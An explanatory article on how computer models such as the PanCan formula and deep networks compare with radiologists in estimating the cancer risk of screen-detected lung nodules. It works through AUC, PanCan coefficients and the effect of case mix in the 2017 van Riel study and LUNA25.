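# Computer models and radiologists compared: estimating the cancer risk of lung nodules found at screening

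## Lung screening, nodules and how accuracy is measured

Lung cancer screening means scanning people who have no symptoms but a high risk of the disease, mostly because they have smoked for decades, so that tumours can be found early enough to treat. The scans show many small spots in the lung, called pulmonary nodules, few of which are cancers. The patient's next step depends on each nodule's estimated malignancy risk, which is the probability that it is cancer or will prove to be cancer within a stated time. Radiologists estimate this risk by eye. Computer models that estimate it for screening nodules have been available since 2013, and several studies have compared them with radiologists on the same scans.

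Comparisons of computer models with radiologists have produced results that look inconsistent. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* (van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues, 2017) compared the PanCan model, a regression formula for malignancy risk, with eleven doctors. The model matched the doctors on one set of nodules and did worse than them on another. In June 2026, *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues) reported that the winning model of LUNA25, an international competition, had beaten the average of 65 radiologists. It outscored 62 of them individually, according to *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026), a news item from Radboudumc, the Dutch hospital that led the competition. Better software surely explains part of the change since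 2017. But in the 2017 study, the model, the doctors and the cancers were the same in both comparisons, and only the benign nodules differed.

### Screening and its trials

Lung screening uses a low-dose CT scan. An X-ray source circles the chest, and a computer assembles the measurements into a stack of thin cross-sections. The scan uses less radiation than an ordinary chest CT and no injected contrast fluid. *Lung Cancer Screening* (Newman and Vincoff, 2024) explains that in the United States the scan is usually appropriate for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years of smoking and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Twenty pack-years is a pack a day for 20 years, or two packs a day for 10. Nearly 25 per cent of eligible Americans now get screened, up from 18.2 per cent in 2022 (Stempniak, *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*, November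 2026).

Four trials supplied the scans for the 2017 comparison and for LUNA25:

- The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), in the United States, scanned people between 2002 and 2007 and found a 20 per cent fall in deaths from lung cancer.
- The Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial (DLCST) supplied every nodule in the 2017 comparison, with about nine years of follow-up.
- The Multicentric Italian Lung Detection trial (MILD) contributed to the European scans on which developers now test their models.
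- NELSON, in the Netherlands and Belgium, is with the NLST one of the two landmark randomised trials showing that screening lowers mortality.

Researchers often train a model on the American scans and test it on the European ones. LUNA25 worked this way, and so did *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule*, which pooled the same three European trials. This keeps training and test cases separate, but the tests draw on a small set of ageing scans (LUNA25's test cases date from 2004 to 2018), and different studies may well have used some of the same patients.

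### Nodules, and how few of them are cancers

A nodule is a roughly round spot on the scan, at most 3 cm across. Most nodules found at screening are much smaller. The median was 5 mm among the benign nodules that van Riel and colleagues drew at random from the Danish trial. A solid nodule hides the lung tissue behind it. A non-solid, or ground-glass, nodule is a hazy patch through which blood vessels are still visible, and a part-solid nodule has both solid and hazy areas. Harmless causes include old calcified scars, inflammation and small lymph nodes along the fissures between the lobes of the lung.

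About a quarter of first screening scans are positive for a nodule, according to *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk*. In *Performance of lung cancer prediction models for screening detected incidental and biopsied nodules*, Li (2025) estimates that 1.57 million Americans a year are found to have at least one nodule, including those found on scans done for other reasons. According to Li, 95 per cent of indeterminate nodules, those that are neither clearly benign nor clearly cancer, turn out to be benign.

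The proportion of nodules found to be malignant in the trials varies with how people count. Van Riel and colleagues reported 6,786 nodules in the first round of the NLST and only 168 people who were eventually diagnosed with lung cancer, or one for every 40 nodules. That number of cancers seems low, because the LUNA25 training set has 555 malignant nodules from first-round NLST scans, alongside 5,608 benign ones. A second 2017 paper by van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues, *Malignancy risk estimation of screen-detected nodules at baseline CT*, gives Danish figures of 70 cancers and 860 benign nodules. Radiologists first marked 29 of those cancers on a later round's scan, so roughly one nodule in twenty on the first scans was malignant. On any of these counts, benign nodules outnumber cancers by at least ten to one.

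### What follows an estimate

Doctors seldom operate on a suspicious nodule without further tests. LUNA25's *Reader Study* page describes the three usual routes, which depend on the estimated cancer risk. People with a low estimated risk return to regular screening, typically with another scan in a year. Those at intermediate risk have an early repeat scan after some months, because a cancer will probably have grown by then and a scar will not. Those at high risk are followed up immediately, with a referral to a lung specialist or a PET/CT scan, which shows where tissue is taking up unusual amounts of a radioactive sugar. If doctors still suspect cancer, they take a tissue sample (a biopsy).

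The probabilities of cancer that trigger these steps may seem low. Van Riel and colleagues, in their paper on first scans, list published cut-offs for the PanCan model. Below 1.5 per cent, the next scan can wait two years, and from 1.5 to 6 per cent it comes after one year. Between 6 and 30 per cent, the person returns in three months. Direct referral starts at 30 per cent, so a patient may be referred to a specialist even though the nodule is probably harmless.

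American radiologists classify screening results with Lung-RADS, which the American College of Radiology created in 2014 to standardise reporting and follow-up and revised in 2019 and 2022, according to *ACR Lung-RADS v2022* (2024). The categories depend on a nodule's type, size and growth. For a solid nodule on a first scan, the American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022) prescribes the next routine scan in 12 months if the mean diameter is under 6 mm (category 2), a scan in six months if it is 6 mm to just under 8 mm (category 3), and one in three months if it is 8 mm to just under 15 mm (category 4A). At 15 mm or more (category 4B), the options include PET/CT and tissue sampling. New or growing nodules reach the higher categories at smaller sizes. The college expects about 84 per cent of people to fall into categories 1 and 2, which count as a negative screen. Lung-RADS does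 not estimate the probability that an individual nodule is cancerous, but the college encourages radiologists to consult the PanCan calculator for category 4B.

If the estimate is too high, a healthy person may undergo a biopsy, which Li says can lead to complications, expense, anxiety and, in some cases, death. Even an unnecessary repeat scan brings radiation and months of worry. If the estimate is too low, a cancer has another year to grow, and lung cancer kills so many people largely because doctors tend to diagnose it late. Overestimates are far more common because far more nodules are benign than cancerous, but underestimates are usually worse for the person concerned. Measures of accuracy do not determine how many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for one earlier diagnosis.

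### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that test positive, and specificity is the share of benign nodules that test negative. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which a nodule counts as positive.

In a hypothetical set of five nodules, two are cancers, with scores of 40 and 10, and three are benign, with scores of 20, 5 and 2. At a threshold of 30, only the cancer scored 40 is positive, so sensitivity is 50 per cent and specificity is 100 per cent. At a threshold of 8, both cancers are positive, but so is the benign nodule scored 20. Sensitivity rises to 100 per cent and specificity falls to 67 per cent, even though the scores are the same. Comparing radiologists who use different thresholds may therefore measure how readily they call a nodule positive as much as how well they tell cancers from benign nodules.

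To get round this, most of the studies report the AUC. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area also has a much simpler meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign nodule, and with five nodules anyone can work it out by hand by comparing each cancer with each benign nodule:

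| | Benign, 20 | Benign, 5 | Benign, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 40 | right order | right order | right order |
| Cancer, 10 | wrong order | right order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. In LUNA25, the winning model reached 0.78 and the average radiologist 0.70, so out of 100 such pairs, the model would order about 78 correctly and the radiologist about 70.

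For a given set of nodules, the AUC depends only on the order of their scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83, so a good AUC does not guarantee calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and real cancer rates. The AUC also depends on which benign nodules the cancers are compared with. Replacing the benign nodule scored 20 with an easier one scored 3 raises the AUC from 0.83 to 1, even though the scoring has not improved. An AUC therefore describes a scorer on a particular set of nodules, and figures from different sets are not directly comparable.

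### Finding a nodule and judging it

Headlines about computers and radiologists often confuse finding nodules on a chest scan with estimating how likely a nodule is to be cancer. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2026 review, adds a third task, which is using the entire scan to predict a person's future lung cancer. Commercial products also measure nodules and track them from one scan to the next.

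Accuracy in finding nodules is a poor guide to accuracy in judging whether they are malignant. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, reports that detection models have higher sensitivity than radiologists (86 to 98 per cent against 68 to 76) but lower specificity (78 to 87 per cent against 87 to 92). For judging malignancy, it reports that models are generally better on both measures. However, their sensitivity ranges from 61 to 93 per cent across studies and that of radiologists from 77 to 88, and this overlap makes any general conclusion uncertain. The models' advantage in finding nodules also depends on the scans. The 2026 review describes a test on 102 routine CT examinations with thick, 5 mm sections, in which radiologists found 90 to 94 per cent of the nodules and masses and two commercial systems found 80 to 89 per cent.

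In detection, too, a small loss of specificity affects many people when cancer is rare. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection in CT lung cancer screening*, reviewed eleven studies, most of them of radiologists working with such software. Sensitivity for malignant nodules rose by 3 to 15 percentage points with the software, while specificity fell by 6 to 8. If a million people attended screening and 0.5 per cent of them had cancer, these changes would mean 150 to 750 more cancers found among the 5,000 people with the disease, and 59,700 to 79,600 more people sent for unnecessary CT surveillance among the other 995,000. Even at the favourable end of both ranges, that is about 80 people for each additional cancer. Geppert and colleagues judged all eleven studies to be at high risk of bias, so the exact numbers are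 unreliable, but better studies would still show an imbalance because cancer is rare among those screened.

Better estimates of nodules' cancer risk might reduce the number of people under surveillance, since a good estimate can release people from surveillance as well as put them into it. *Pulmonary nodules*, another recent review, identifies nodules of intermediate risk as the most plausible use for such models, because clinicians and guidelines differ most over what to do next with them. The 2017 comparison and LUNA25 both tested only risk estimation. The organisers had already marked the nodules, so the scores of readers and models did not depend on finding them.

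### How an observer study works

Most of the comparisons are observer studies, in which radiologists or other clinicians (the readers) score a fixed set of cases whose outcomes the investigators know. The 2017 study is a typical example.

A random sample of 300 nodules from a screening programme might include 15 cancers, too few for a stable result, so investigators include more when choosing cases. The 2017 study had 62 cancers among its 300 nodules, and LUNA25 had 100 among 300. Investigators classify nodules as cancer from tissue samples, and as benign after years of follow-up without a cancer.

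Van Riel and colleagues recruited four radiologists, five radiologists in training and two lung specialists from eight institutions in five countries. Each reader first worked through 15 example cases to get used to the software and the scoring, then assessed the real cases in random order. The screen opened on an enlarged view of the nodule, which readers could examine in three planes, and they could also scroll through the rest of the scan.

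Readers scored each nodule from 0 to 100, where 0 meant that all nodules looking like it would be benign and 100 meant that all would be malignant. Nobody told them which features to look for. LUNA25 readers used the same range but also received the patient's age and sex and the nodule's volume and diameter. They also classified each nodule as low, intermediate or high risk, corresponding to the three routes of follow-up. This classification makes it possible to compute sensitivity and specificity at a threshold the reader chose, which a score alone does not.

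The model scores the same nodules as the readers. The investigators then calculate an AUC for the model and for each reader, average the readers' AUCs, and test whether the model's AUC differs from that average by more than chance would produce. The difference could be due to chance because other readers might have scored the same nodules differently, and other nodules might have been easier or harder to judge. The test that van Riel and colleagues used allows for both sources of variation. A study with hundreds of nodules but only three or four readers can still provide rather little evidence about radiologists in general.

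The PanCan model cannot analyze scans itself, so in the 2017 comparison an experienced radiologist had to record each nodule's type, whether its edges were spiky and whether the lungs showed emphysema.

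## How computer models calculate a nodule's risk

In the 2017 comparison, the radiologist's entries went into a formula with nine predictors, simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. Deep networks, the other main kind of model, calculate a score from the image itself and need only the nodule's position. Hospitals can buy either kind. A survey in *Research Presentation Session*, from the European Society of Radiology (ESR), found that nine of 16 nodule products with European certification report a malignancy risk, five using the PanCan model and four using the vendor's own model.

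### The PanCan formula

McWilliams and colleagues published the PanCan model in 2013, using data from a screening trial, the Pan-Canadian Early Detection of Lung Cancer Study. They built it with logistic regression, a statistical method that weights each predictor so that the calculated risks fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model estimates the probability of a lung cancer diagnosis over the next two to four years, according to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of Australia's national screening programme.

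The model has several versions. Version 1b uses only sex and the nodule's size, location and spiculation (spiky edges). Version 2b, which van Riel and colleagues tested against the doctors, adds age, family history, emphysema, nodule type and the number of nodules. Two websites, Omni Calculator and Medical Algorithms, give its coefficients. The calculation starts with a sum, L, which is −6.7892 plus one term for each predictor:

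| Predictor | Term in L | Effect on the odds of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0287 × (age − 62) | × 1.33 for ten more years |
| Sex | 0.6011 if female | × 1.82 |
| Lung cancer in a parent or sibling | 0.2961 if yes | × 1.34 |
| Emphysema | 0.2953 if present | × 1.34 |
| Size (longest diameter d, in mm) | −5.3854 × (1/√(d/10) − 1.5811) | × 7.7 from 6 mm to 12 mm |
| Type | 0.3770 if part-solid, −0.1276 if non-solid, 0 if solid | × 1.46 or × 0.88 |
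| Location | 0.6581 if in an upper lobe | × 1.93 |
| Nodule count | −0.0824 × (count − 4) | × 0.92 for each extra nodule |
| Spiculation | 0.7729 if present | × 2.17 |

The risk is then e^L / (1 + e^L), where e is about 2.718. L is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer. A risk of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 0.25. Adding to L multiplies the odds. Spiculation multiplies them by 2.17 and a position in an upper lobe by 1.93, so a spiculated nodule in an upper lobe has about 4.2 times the odds of a smooth one lower down, if all else is equal.

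The number 1.5811 is the value of 1/√(d/10) for a 4 mm nodule, so a nodule of that size adds nothing to L. L equals the constant −6.7892 for a man of 62 with four nodules, no emphysema and no family history, whose nodule is solid, smooth, 4 mm across and outside the upper lobes. His risk is 0.11 per cent, or roughly one in 900.

Spiculation, one of the predictors, means fine strands running from the nodule's edge into the surrounding lung, often because a tumour is growing into the tissue or pulling on it. In *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020) reported that, in a German screening trial, spiculation appeared in 13 of 32 cancers on first scans but in only 79 of 2,851 benign nodules. Emphysema, another predictor, is damage to the air sacs, usually from smoking. A high nodule count lowers the risk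 of each nodule, probably because old infections tend to leave many scars.

The term for sex is more surprising, since it nearly doubles the odds of cancer for women. The German trial shows no sign of this. Women made up 31 per cent of the participants with malignant nodules and 34 per cent of those with only benign ones. But the cancer group had only 54 people, too few to rule out a real difference.

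The shorter version, 1b, did almost as well in the trial, with an AUC of 0.93 on nodules from first scans, compared with 0.94 for version 2b. The trial had no data on family history, so 2b ran without that predictor, but its other four extra predictors evidently contributed little.

### One person, two sizes of nodule

Suppose a woman of 66 has emphysema, no family history of lung cancer and a single nodule, which is solid, smooth and in an upper lobe. Apart from size, her terms are:

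−6.7892 + 0.1148 (age) + 0.6011 (sex) + 0.2953 (emphysema) + 0.6581 (upper lobe) + 0.2472 (three nodules fewer than four) = −4.8727

If the nodule measures 6 mm, the size term is 1.5625 and L comes to −3.3102, for a risk of 3.5 per cent. At 12 mm the size term is 3.5989 and L is −1.2738, for a risk of 22 per cent. With the published cut-offs described earlier, she would have her next scan after a year in the first case and after three months in the second. Other diameters give these results for the same woman:

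| Diameter | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0.8% |
| 6 mm | 3.5% |
| 8 mm | 8.5% |
| 12 mm | 22% |
| 24 mm | 54% |

Doubling a nodule's diameter from 6 to 12 mm raises the odds of cancer about as much as spiculation, an upper-lobe position and female sex combined. Doubling it again, to 24 mm, multiplies the odds by only 4.2, because the square root in the model flattens the curve for large nodules.

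Most of the model's ability to rank nodules comes from nodule size. When van Riel and colleagues ran the model with size as its only input, its AUC on the cancers and the randomly chosen benign nodules was 0.918, compared with 0.932 with all nine predictors. Relying on size is reasonable in ordinary screening, where most benign nodules are small, but it leaves the model with little information to distinguish a cancer from a benign nodule of the same size.

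### Human judgement in the inputs

The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but two readers may enter different ones. If one measures the woman's nodule at 5 mm and the other at 7 mm, her calculated risk is 1.8 per cent or 5.8 per cent. A disagreement about the nodule's edges matters more. At 6 mm, it scores 3.5 per cent if smooth and 7.3 per cent if spiculated, and the higher score brings her next scan forward from one year to three months. At 12 mm, the scores are 22 and 38 per cent, and only the higher score passes the cut-off for direct referral to a specialist.

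Such disagreements are likely because spiculation has no sharp boundary. In the German trial, the shape of 766 of the 3,903 nodules (about one in five) was recorded as "unclear". The formula has no such option, so the user has to enter yes or no.

Studies also define the predictors differently. In the 2017 comparison, the radiologist judged emphysema by eye, and a trace counted as much as severe disease. González Maldonado and colleagues used software that measured lung density. Van Riel and colleagues describe the nodule count as the number of additional nodules, while the Australian protocol uses the total, but this changes the odds by only about 8 per cent. How the reader classifies a nodule before the calculation has a larger effect. In the 2017 study, completely calcified nodules and small lymph nodes beside a fissure received a score of zero, so a reader who mistook a small cancer for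 such a lymph node would score it zero regardless of the other predictors.

Software can detect and measure nodules, and 14 of the 16 products in the ESR survey do so for both solid and subsolid nodules. Automated measurements are more repeatable than manual ones, but any error the software makes in outlining a nodule affects the risk score.

### How a deep network learns

A deep network works from the scan itself rather than from a list of predictors. To train it, developers cut a small block, or patch, out of each scan around the nodule and label each patch malignant or benign. The patch is a grid of numbers, each giving the density of a tiny volume of tissue.

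Models that analyze images are usually convolutional networks, which move small filters across the image. Each filter is a set of weights that produces a high number wherever the image has a certain local pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as a lobed outline. A final layer combines the results into one number between 0 and 1.

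At first the weights are random and the scores are meaningless. During training, the computer scores a batch of patches, compares the scores with the labels, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The network learns to use any features of the patch that are associated with cancer and reduce its errors on the training nodules. These may include diameter and spiculation, though nobody programs the network to look for them, and features that radiologists have no name for.

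In *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, Venkadesh, Setio and colleagues (2021) describe a network from Radboud University Medical Center that later studies have used repeatedly. They developed it with 16,077 nodules from the NLST, 1,249 of them malignant. The scans came from 33 American centres and date from 2002 to 2004, according to *Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Prediction*, the algorithm's fact sheet on the Grand Challenge platform. Each nodule was classified as malignant or benign based on tissue or at least two years of follow-up scans.

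The Radboud model is an ensemble: several networks score each nodule, and the model combines their results. The two-dimensional networks analyse flat sections through the nodule, while the three-dimensional ones process the whole block and can detect how the shape changes from one section to the next. Combining the results cancels out some errors, because networks of different designs make partly different mistakes.

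The model takes a low-dose scan and the nodule's coordinates, and returns a raw score between 0 and 1 along with an adjusted score. The developers made the adjustment by Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the raw scores so that they correspond better to actual cancer rates. This doesn't change how the nodules rank, so the AUC stays the same.

Only 7.8 per cent of the training nodules were malignant. A network that scored every nodule as benign would have been right 92 per cent of the time but missed every cancer, so developers often give more weight to errors on malignant nodules. The number of training nodules may matter less than one would expect. *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports that Obreja and colleagues trained a model on different shares of the same 16,077 nodules. The model did as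 well with 80 per cent of the nodules as with all of them, and with 20 per cent it was still close to the level of 11 clinicians.

### What each kind of model can use

Venkadesh and colleagues tested both models on all 883 nodules in a Danish test set, 65 of them malignant. The network had an AUC of 0.93 and the PanCan model 0.90, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The gap was much wider in a later European test, where the 180 cancers and 360 benign nodules were similar in size, so size could not separate them. In that test, the network had an AUC of 0.79 and the PanCan model 0.60, according to RSNA.

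In one of the European cases, a man of 74 had a 9.7 mm nodule that proved to be a squamous cell carcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The network estimated the risk at 32.3 per cent and the PanCan model at 3.2 per cent, according to *Lung Cancer Screening: AI to reduce false positives*. RSNA's *AI Estimates Lung Cancer Risk* (2025) lists the inputs: no family history, no emphysema, no spiculation, a position outside the upper lobes, and four nodules. Only his age and the nodule's size raised L above its starting value, and for a solid nodule the formula gives the published 3.2 per cent. Something in the image must have led the network to its higher score, but the score does not show what.

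A neural network may use image features that the nine predictors leave out or record only as present or absent, such as uneven density inside the nodule, the degree of spiculation, air bubbles, distortion of the nearby lung, and pulling on the lung's lining. Size also affects its estimate, since a 12 mm nodule fills more of the image patch than a 6 mm one.

The Radboud network receives only the image, so it has no direct information about the patient's age, sex or family history, all of which the PanCan model uses. Neither model includes smoking history. This may matter less in a screening trial, because everyone in one has smoked heavily. In the German trial, people with malignant nodules and people with benign ones had smoked for the same median time, 37.5 years, and the same median number of cigarettes a day. Neither model takes account of an earlier cancer or a recent chest infection,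 which a doctor may know about.

The PanCan model is much easier to check than the Radboud network, because a doctor who doubts a PanCan result can go through the model's nine terms and find the one responsible. Grand Challenge states that the Radboud network is not interpretable and gives no rationale for a high score, and it restricts the network to research on screening nodules.

### Newer designs

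The winning system in LUNA25 came from a German start-up, and Radboudumc did not describe its design when announcing the result. The organisers gave every team working baseline code, which they could replace, and encouraged them to combine several models. The training labels identified which nodules were malignant but not which part of the patch showed it. One entry, described in Park and Jung's *Explainable Multi-Scale Multiple Instance Learning for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction*, addressed this by treating the patch as a collection of smaller pieces at several scales and learning from the label of the whole how much each piece should count.

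A more elaborate design is DeepFAN, which Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment*. It has three parts:

- A vision transformer divides the image into pieces and relates each piece to all the others, however far apart they are. It captures the nodule's overall form and its surroundings.
- A three-dimensional convolutional network extracts fine local detail, such as density, spiculation and lobulation.
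- A graph network, which learns relations between linked items, merges the two sets of features before the model calculates its score.

The full combination had a higher AUC than any version with a part removed or replaced. The transformer's broad features contributed more to the scores than the local detail did, which suggests that a nodule's surroundings hold useful information.

DeepFAN was trained on very different data from the Radboud network. Its 7,873 training nodules came from Chinese hospitals, all had been diagnosed from tissue, and 78 per cent were malignant. Zhu and colleagues then tested it on 17,892 NLST nodules, of which only 6 per cent were malignant. The AUC was 0.943, and the model classified 89 per cent of the cancers and 90 per cent of the benign nodules correctly. But only 36 per cent of the nodules it classified as malignant were cancers, because there were nearly 16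 benign nodules for every malignant one. Three of the lead authors work for Deepwise, the company that owns the model, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence.

*JECT* (2026) returns to logistic regression but applies it to the output of a neural network. The network has already learned general features of chest CT by predicting hidden parts of a scan from the rest, which requires no cancer labels. To score a nodule, the logistic regression uses the network's numerical summary of the region at the nodule's centre and the average of its summaries of the neighbouring regions. This last step has the same form as the PanCan formula, but its predictors have no plain meaning. The method also lowers the scans' resolution to save computation, so each grid point covers 1.5 mm and a 6 mm nodule is only four points wide.

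*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a way to make the predictors meaningful to doctors again. A large pretrained network first estimates eight properties that radiologists use, including spiculation, lobulation and texture, and a simpler model calculates the malignancy risk from them. A doctor could see that a high score depends on spiculation, and correct that estimate if it looks wrong. Variation among radiologists still affects the risk score, though, because the network learned the eight properties from the ratings of up to four radiologists per nodule. Taking the median rating reduces the effect of any one radiologist's habits, but not of habits they share.

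### Scores for a nodule and scores for a scan

These models each estimate the risk of one nodule, but others produce a single score for the whole scan, and so for the person. An early example, by Liao and colleagues, won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a public competition. According to *Towards radiologist-level cancer risk assessment*, it detected nodules and then fed five of them into a second network, which calculated one risk. A later model by Ardila and colleagues also uses the full scan, and can also use an earlier one if available. Sybil, which Mikhael and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts a person's future lung cancer risk from a single low-dose scan, according to the reference in *Tri-Reader* (2026).

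A risk score can apply to a single nodule or to the whole person. If a person has five nodules, each with an independent 3 per cent risk of cancer, the chance that at least one is cancerous is about 14 per cent. The 14 per cent figure helps in deciding how soon the person should return, but not which nodule to biopsy. Health Imaging notes that the 2017 competition models estimated the likelihood of lung cancer within a year but could not locate the cancer.

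Their AUCs also mean different things, because a nodule-level AUC compares pairs of nodules and a scan-level AUC compares pairs of people. Suppose one person has a cancer that scores 30 and a benign nodule that scores 50, and a second person has one benign nodule that scores 20. The cancer scores higher than one of the two benign nodules, so the nodule-level AUC is 0.5. If each person's score is that of their highest-scoring nodule, the person with cancer scores 50 and the other scores 20, so the scan-level AUC is a perfect 1. But the model gave its highest score to a benign nodule, and a biopsy of that nodule would miss the cancer.

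Twelve radiologists in the trial by Zhu and colleagues assessed 463 nodules in 400 patients without help from the model. Their average AUC was 0.667 when the investigators counted by nodule and 0.733 when they counted by patient, although the readers and scans were the same. The difference of 0.066 is nearly as large as the LUNA25 winner's 0.08 lead over the average radiologist.

Scan-level tests can also include people with no nodules, who are easy to rank below someone with a tumour. But the tests are harder in another way, because a model that predicts future cancer has to give high scores to people whose tumours are not yet visible. A scan-level AUC may therefore be higher or lower than a nodule-level one for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. According to LUNA25's *Task for AI* page, every team had to provide a score for each nodule, as the PanCan model does, so the competition's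 AUCs are nodule-level.

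## Case mix and nodule size

The 2017 comparison by van Riel and colleagues produced two different results because it used two test sets with different case mixes, or kinds of nodule. The investigators began with all 60 participants in the Danish trial who had a malignant nodule, then added two groups of 120 people with benign nodules. The first group was drawn at random from everyone screened, so its nodules had the sizes usual in screening. The second, called size-matched, was also drawn at random but with a preference for nodules over 10 mm, so that the benign nodules would be about as large as the cancers. Two nodules in the second group turned into cancers during the nine years of follow-up, and the investigators moved them to the cancer group, which left 62 cancers, 120 random benign nodules and 118 size-matched ones.

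| | Cancers | Random benign | Size-matched benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median diameter | 12 mm | 5 mm | 9 mm |
| Mean diameter | 15 mm | 6 mm | 12 mm |
| Emphysema | 74% | 52% | 74% |
| In an upper lobe | 63% | 42% | 54% |
| Part-solid | 16% | 1% | 9% |
| Spiculated | 35% | 3% | 6% |
| Calcified | 0% | 20% | 14% |

The larger benign nodules resembled the cancers in other ways too. Emphysema was equally common in people with these nodules and people with cancer, and the shares of part-solid and upper-lobe nodules were closer. The PanCan model uses all of these features, so matching for size weakened several of its predictors.

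### Two results from one study

These are the AUCs for the model and the eleven readers:

| | Against random benign nodules | Against size-matched benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| PanCan, all nine predictors (2b) | 0.932 | 0.706 |
| PanCan, four predictors (1b) | 0.920 | 0.695 |
| PanCan, size only | 0.918 | 0.687 |
| All 11 readers, average | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| Four radiologists | 0.919 | 0.844 |
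| Seven trainees and lung specialists | 0.905 | 0.804 |

On the random nodules, the model's lead of 0.022 was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). If the model and the readers were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 18 of every 100 such studies. But the model performed better at specificities above 80 per cent, the range that matters most in screening because benign nodules are so common.

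On the size-matched nodules, the readers' average AUC was 0.113 higher than the model's (p < 0.001). All eleven readers had a higher AUC than the model, and the difference was significant for ten of them. The readers' average AUC fell by 0.091 on these nodules, while the model's fell by 0.226.

The model went wrong on the larger benign nodules. Its median risk was 0.4 per cent for the random benign nodules and 4.6 per cent for the size-matched ones, more than ten times as high. The readers' median score rose only from 2 to 5, although they gave the cancers a median of 50. They evidently recognised many of the larger benign nodules as harmless, whereas the model raised its estimate because the nodules were large.

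### What the readers saw

After scoring each nodule's risk, seven of the readers also recorded which of 14 visible features it had. A feature counted as present if at least four of the seven reported it. With so many features to test, a few would probably differ between cancers and benign nodules by luck, so van Riel and colleagues accepted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.004, instead of the usual 0.05. Four features passed:

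| | Cancers | Size-matched benign |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculation | 32% | 3% |
| Distortion of the surrounding lung | 23% | 6% |
| Pulling on the lung's lining or a fissure | 19% | 5% |
| Well-defined border | 16% | 55% |

Spiculation is the only one of the four that the PanCan model includes, and its weight in the model is rather low for this set. In the data entered into the formula, 22 of the 62 cancers and 7 of the 118 size-matched benign nodules were spiculated. The odds of cancer were nearly nine times as high for a spiculated nodule as for one without spiculation, but the formula multiplies the odds by only 2.17. Seven spiculated benign nodules are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of the plausible range is about 3.5.

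None of these features would be enough alone. Two thirds of the cancers had no spiculation, and one in six had the smooth, sharp border that usually suggests a harmless nodule. The study also can't prove that the readers' advantage came from the listed features, because the same people judged the risk first and then the features. A reader who already suspects cancer may be more likely to call an edge spiculated.

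The readers and the formula were each wrong about some nodules. On a scale of 0 to 100, the readers gave a 9 mm ground-glass cancer an average score of 58, while the formula put its cancer risk at 4 per cent. They scored a 16.5 mm solid benign nodule at 14, compared with the formula's 37 per cent. But the readers gave a 13 mm part-solid benign nodule a score of 65, and the formula put it at only 14 per cent. Both missed a 4 mm solid cancer, which the readers scored at 9.5 and the formula at 0.3 per cent. The readers did not use the scale in the same way as the formula, so these numbers are mainly useful for showing which nodules each rated as suspicious.

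### Two details that helped the model

After matching, the cancers were still 3 mm larger on average. Size alone had an AUC of 0.687, whereas exact matching would have reduced it to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Van Riel and colleagues point out that the remaining size difference favoured both the readers and the model. It probably favoured the model more, because the model relies more on size. The other eight predictors together raised its AUC by only 0.019.

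The model also benefited from automatically scoring calcified nodules and small lymph nodes as zero, because the PanCan study had excluded them as almost certainly benign. By van Riel and colleagues' counts, this applied to 33 of the 120 random benign nodules and 23 of the 118 size-matched ones, assuming that no nodule was in both categories. No cancer scored below 0.3 per cent, so the model ranked every cancer above these nodules. Without them, its AUC would be about 0.91 against the random nodules and 0.63 against the size-matched ones. The zeros came from a radiologist who had looked at the scans and recognised the nodules as harmless, not from the formula. The readers could recognise such nodules too, so it is fair to leave them in, but the AUC of 0.706 against the size-matched nodules overstates what the nine predictors achieved.

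### How the mix changes the winner

In a test set with both random and size-matched benign nodules, each cancer–benign pair involves one kind or the other, so the overall AUC is a weighted average. With w as the share of the benign nodules that are random:

AUC of the mixture = w × AUC against random nodules + (1 − w) × AUC against size-matched nodules

If random nodules make up a share w of the mix and size-matched nodules make up the rest, the model's lead over the readers is 0.022 × w − 0.113 × (1 − w). This is positive only if w is greater than 0.113 / 0.135, or about 84 per cent. The readers trail by 0.022 on random nodules but lead by 0.113 on size-matched ones, so the model is ahead overall only if there are more than five random nodules for each size-matched one.

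| Random share of the benign nodules | PanCan model | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.932 | 0.910 |
| 90% | 0.909 | 0.901 |
| 80% | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| 60% | 0.842 | 0.874 |
| 0% | 0.706 | 0.819 |

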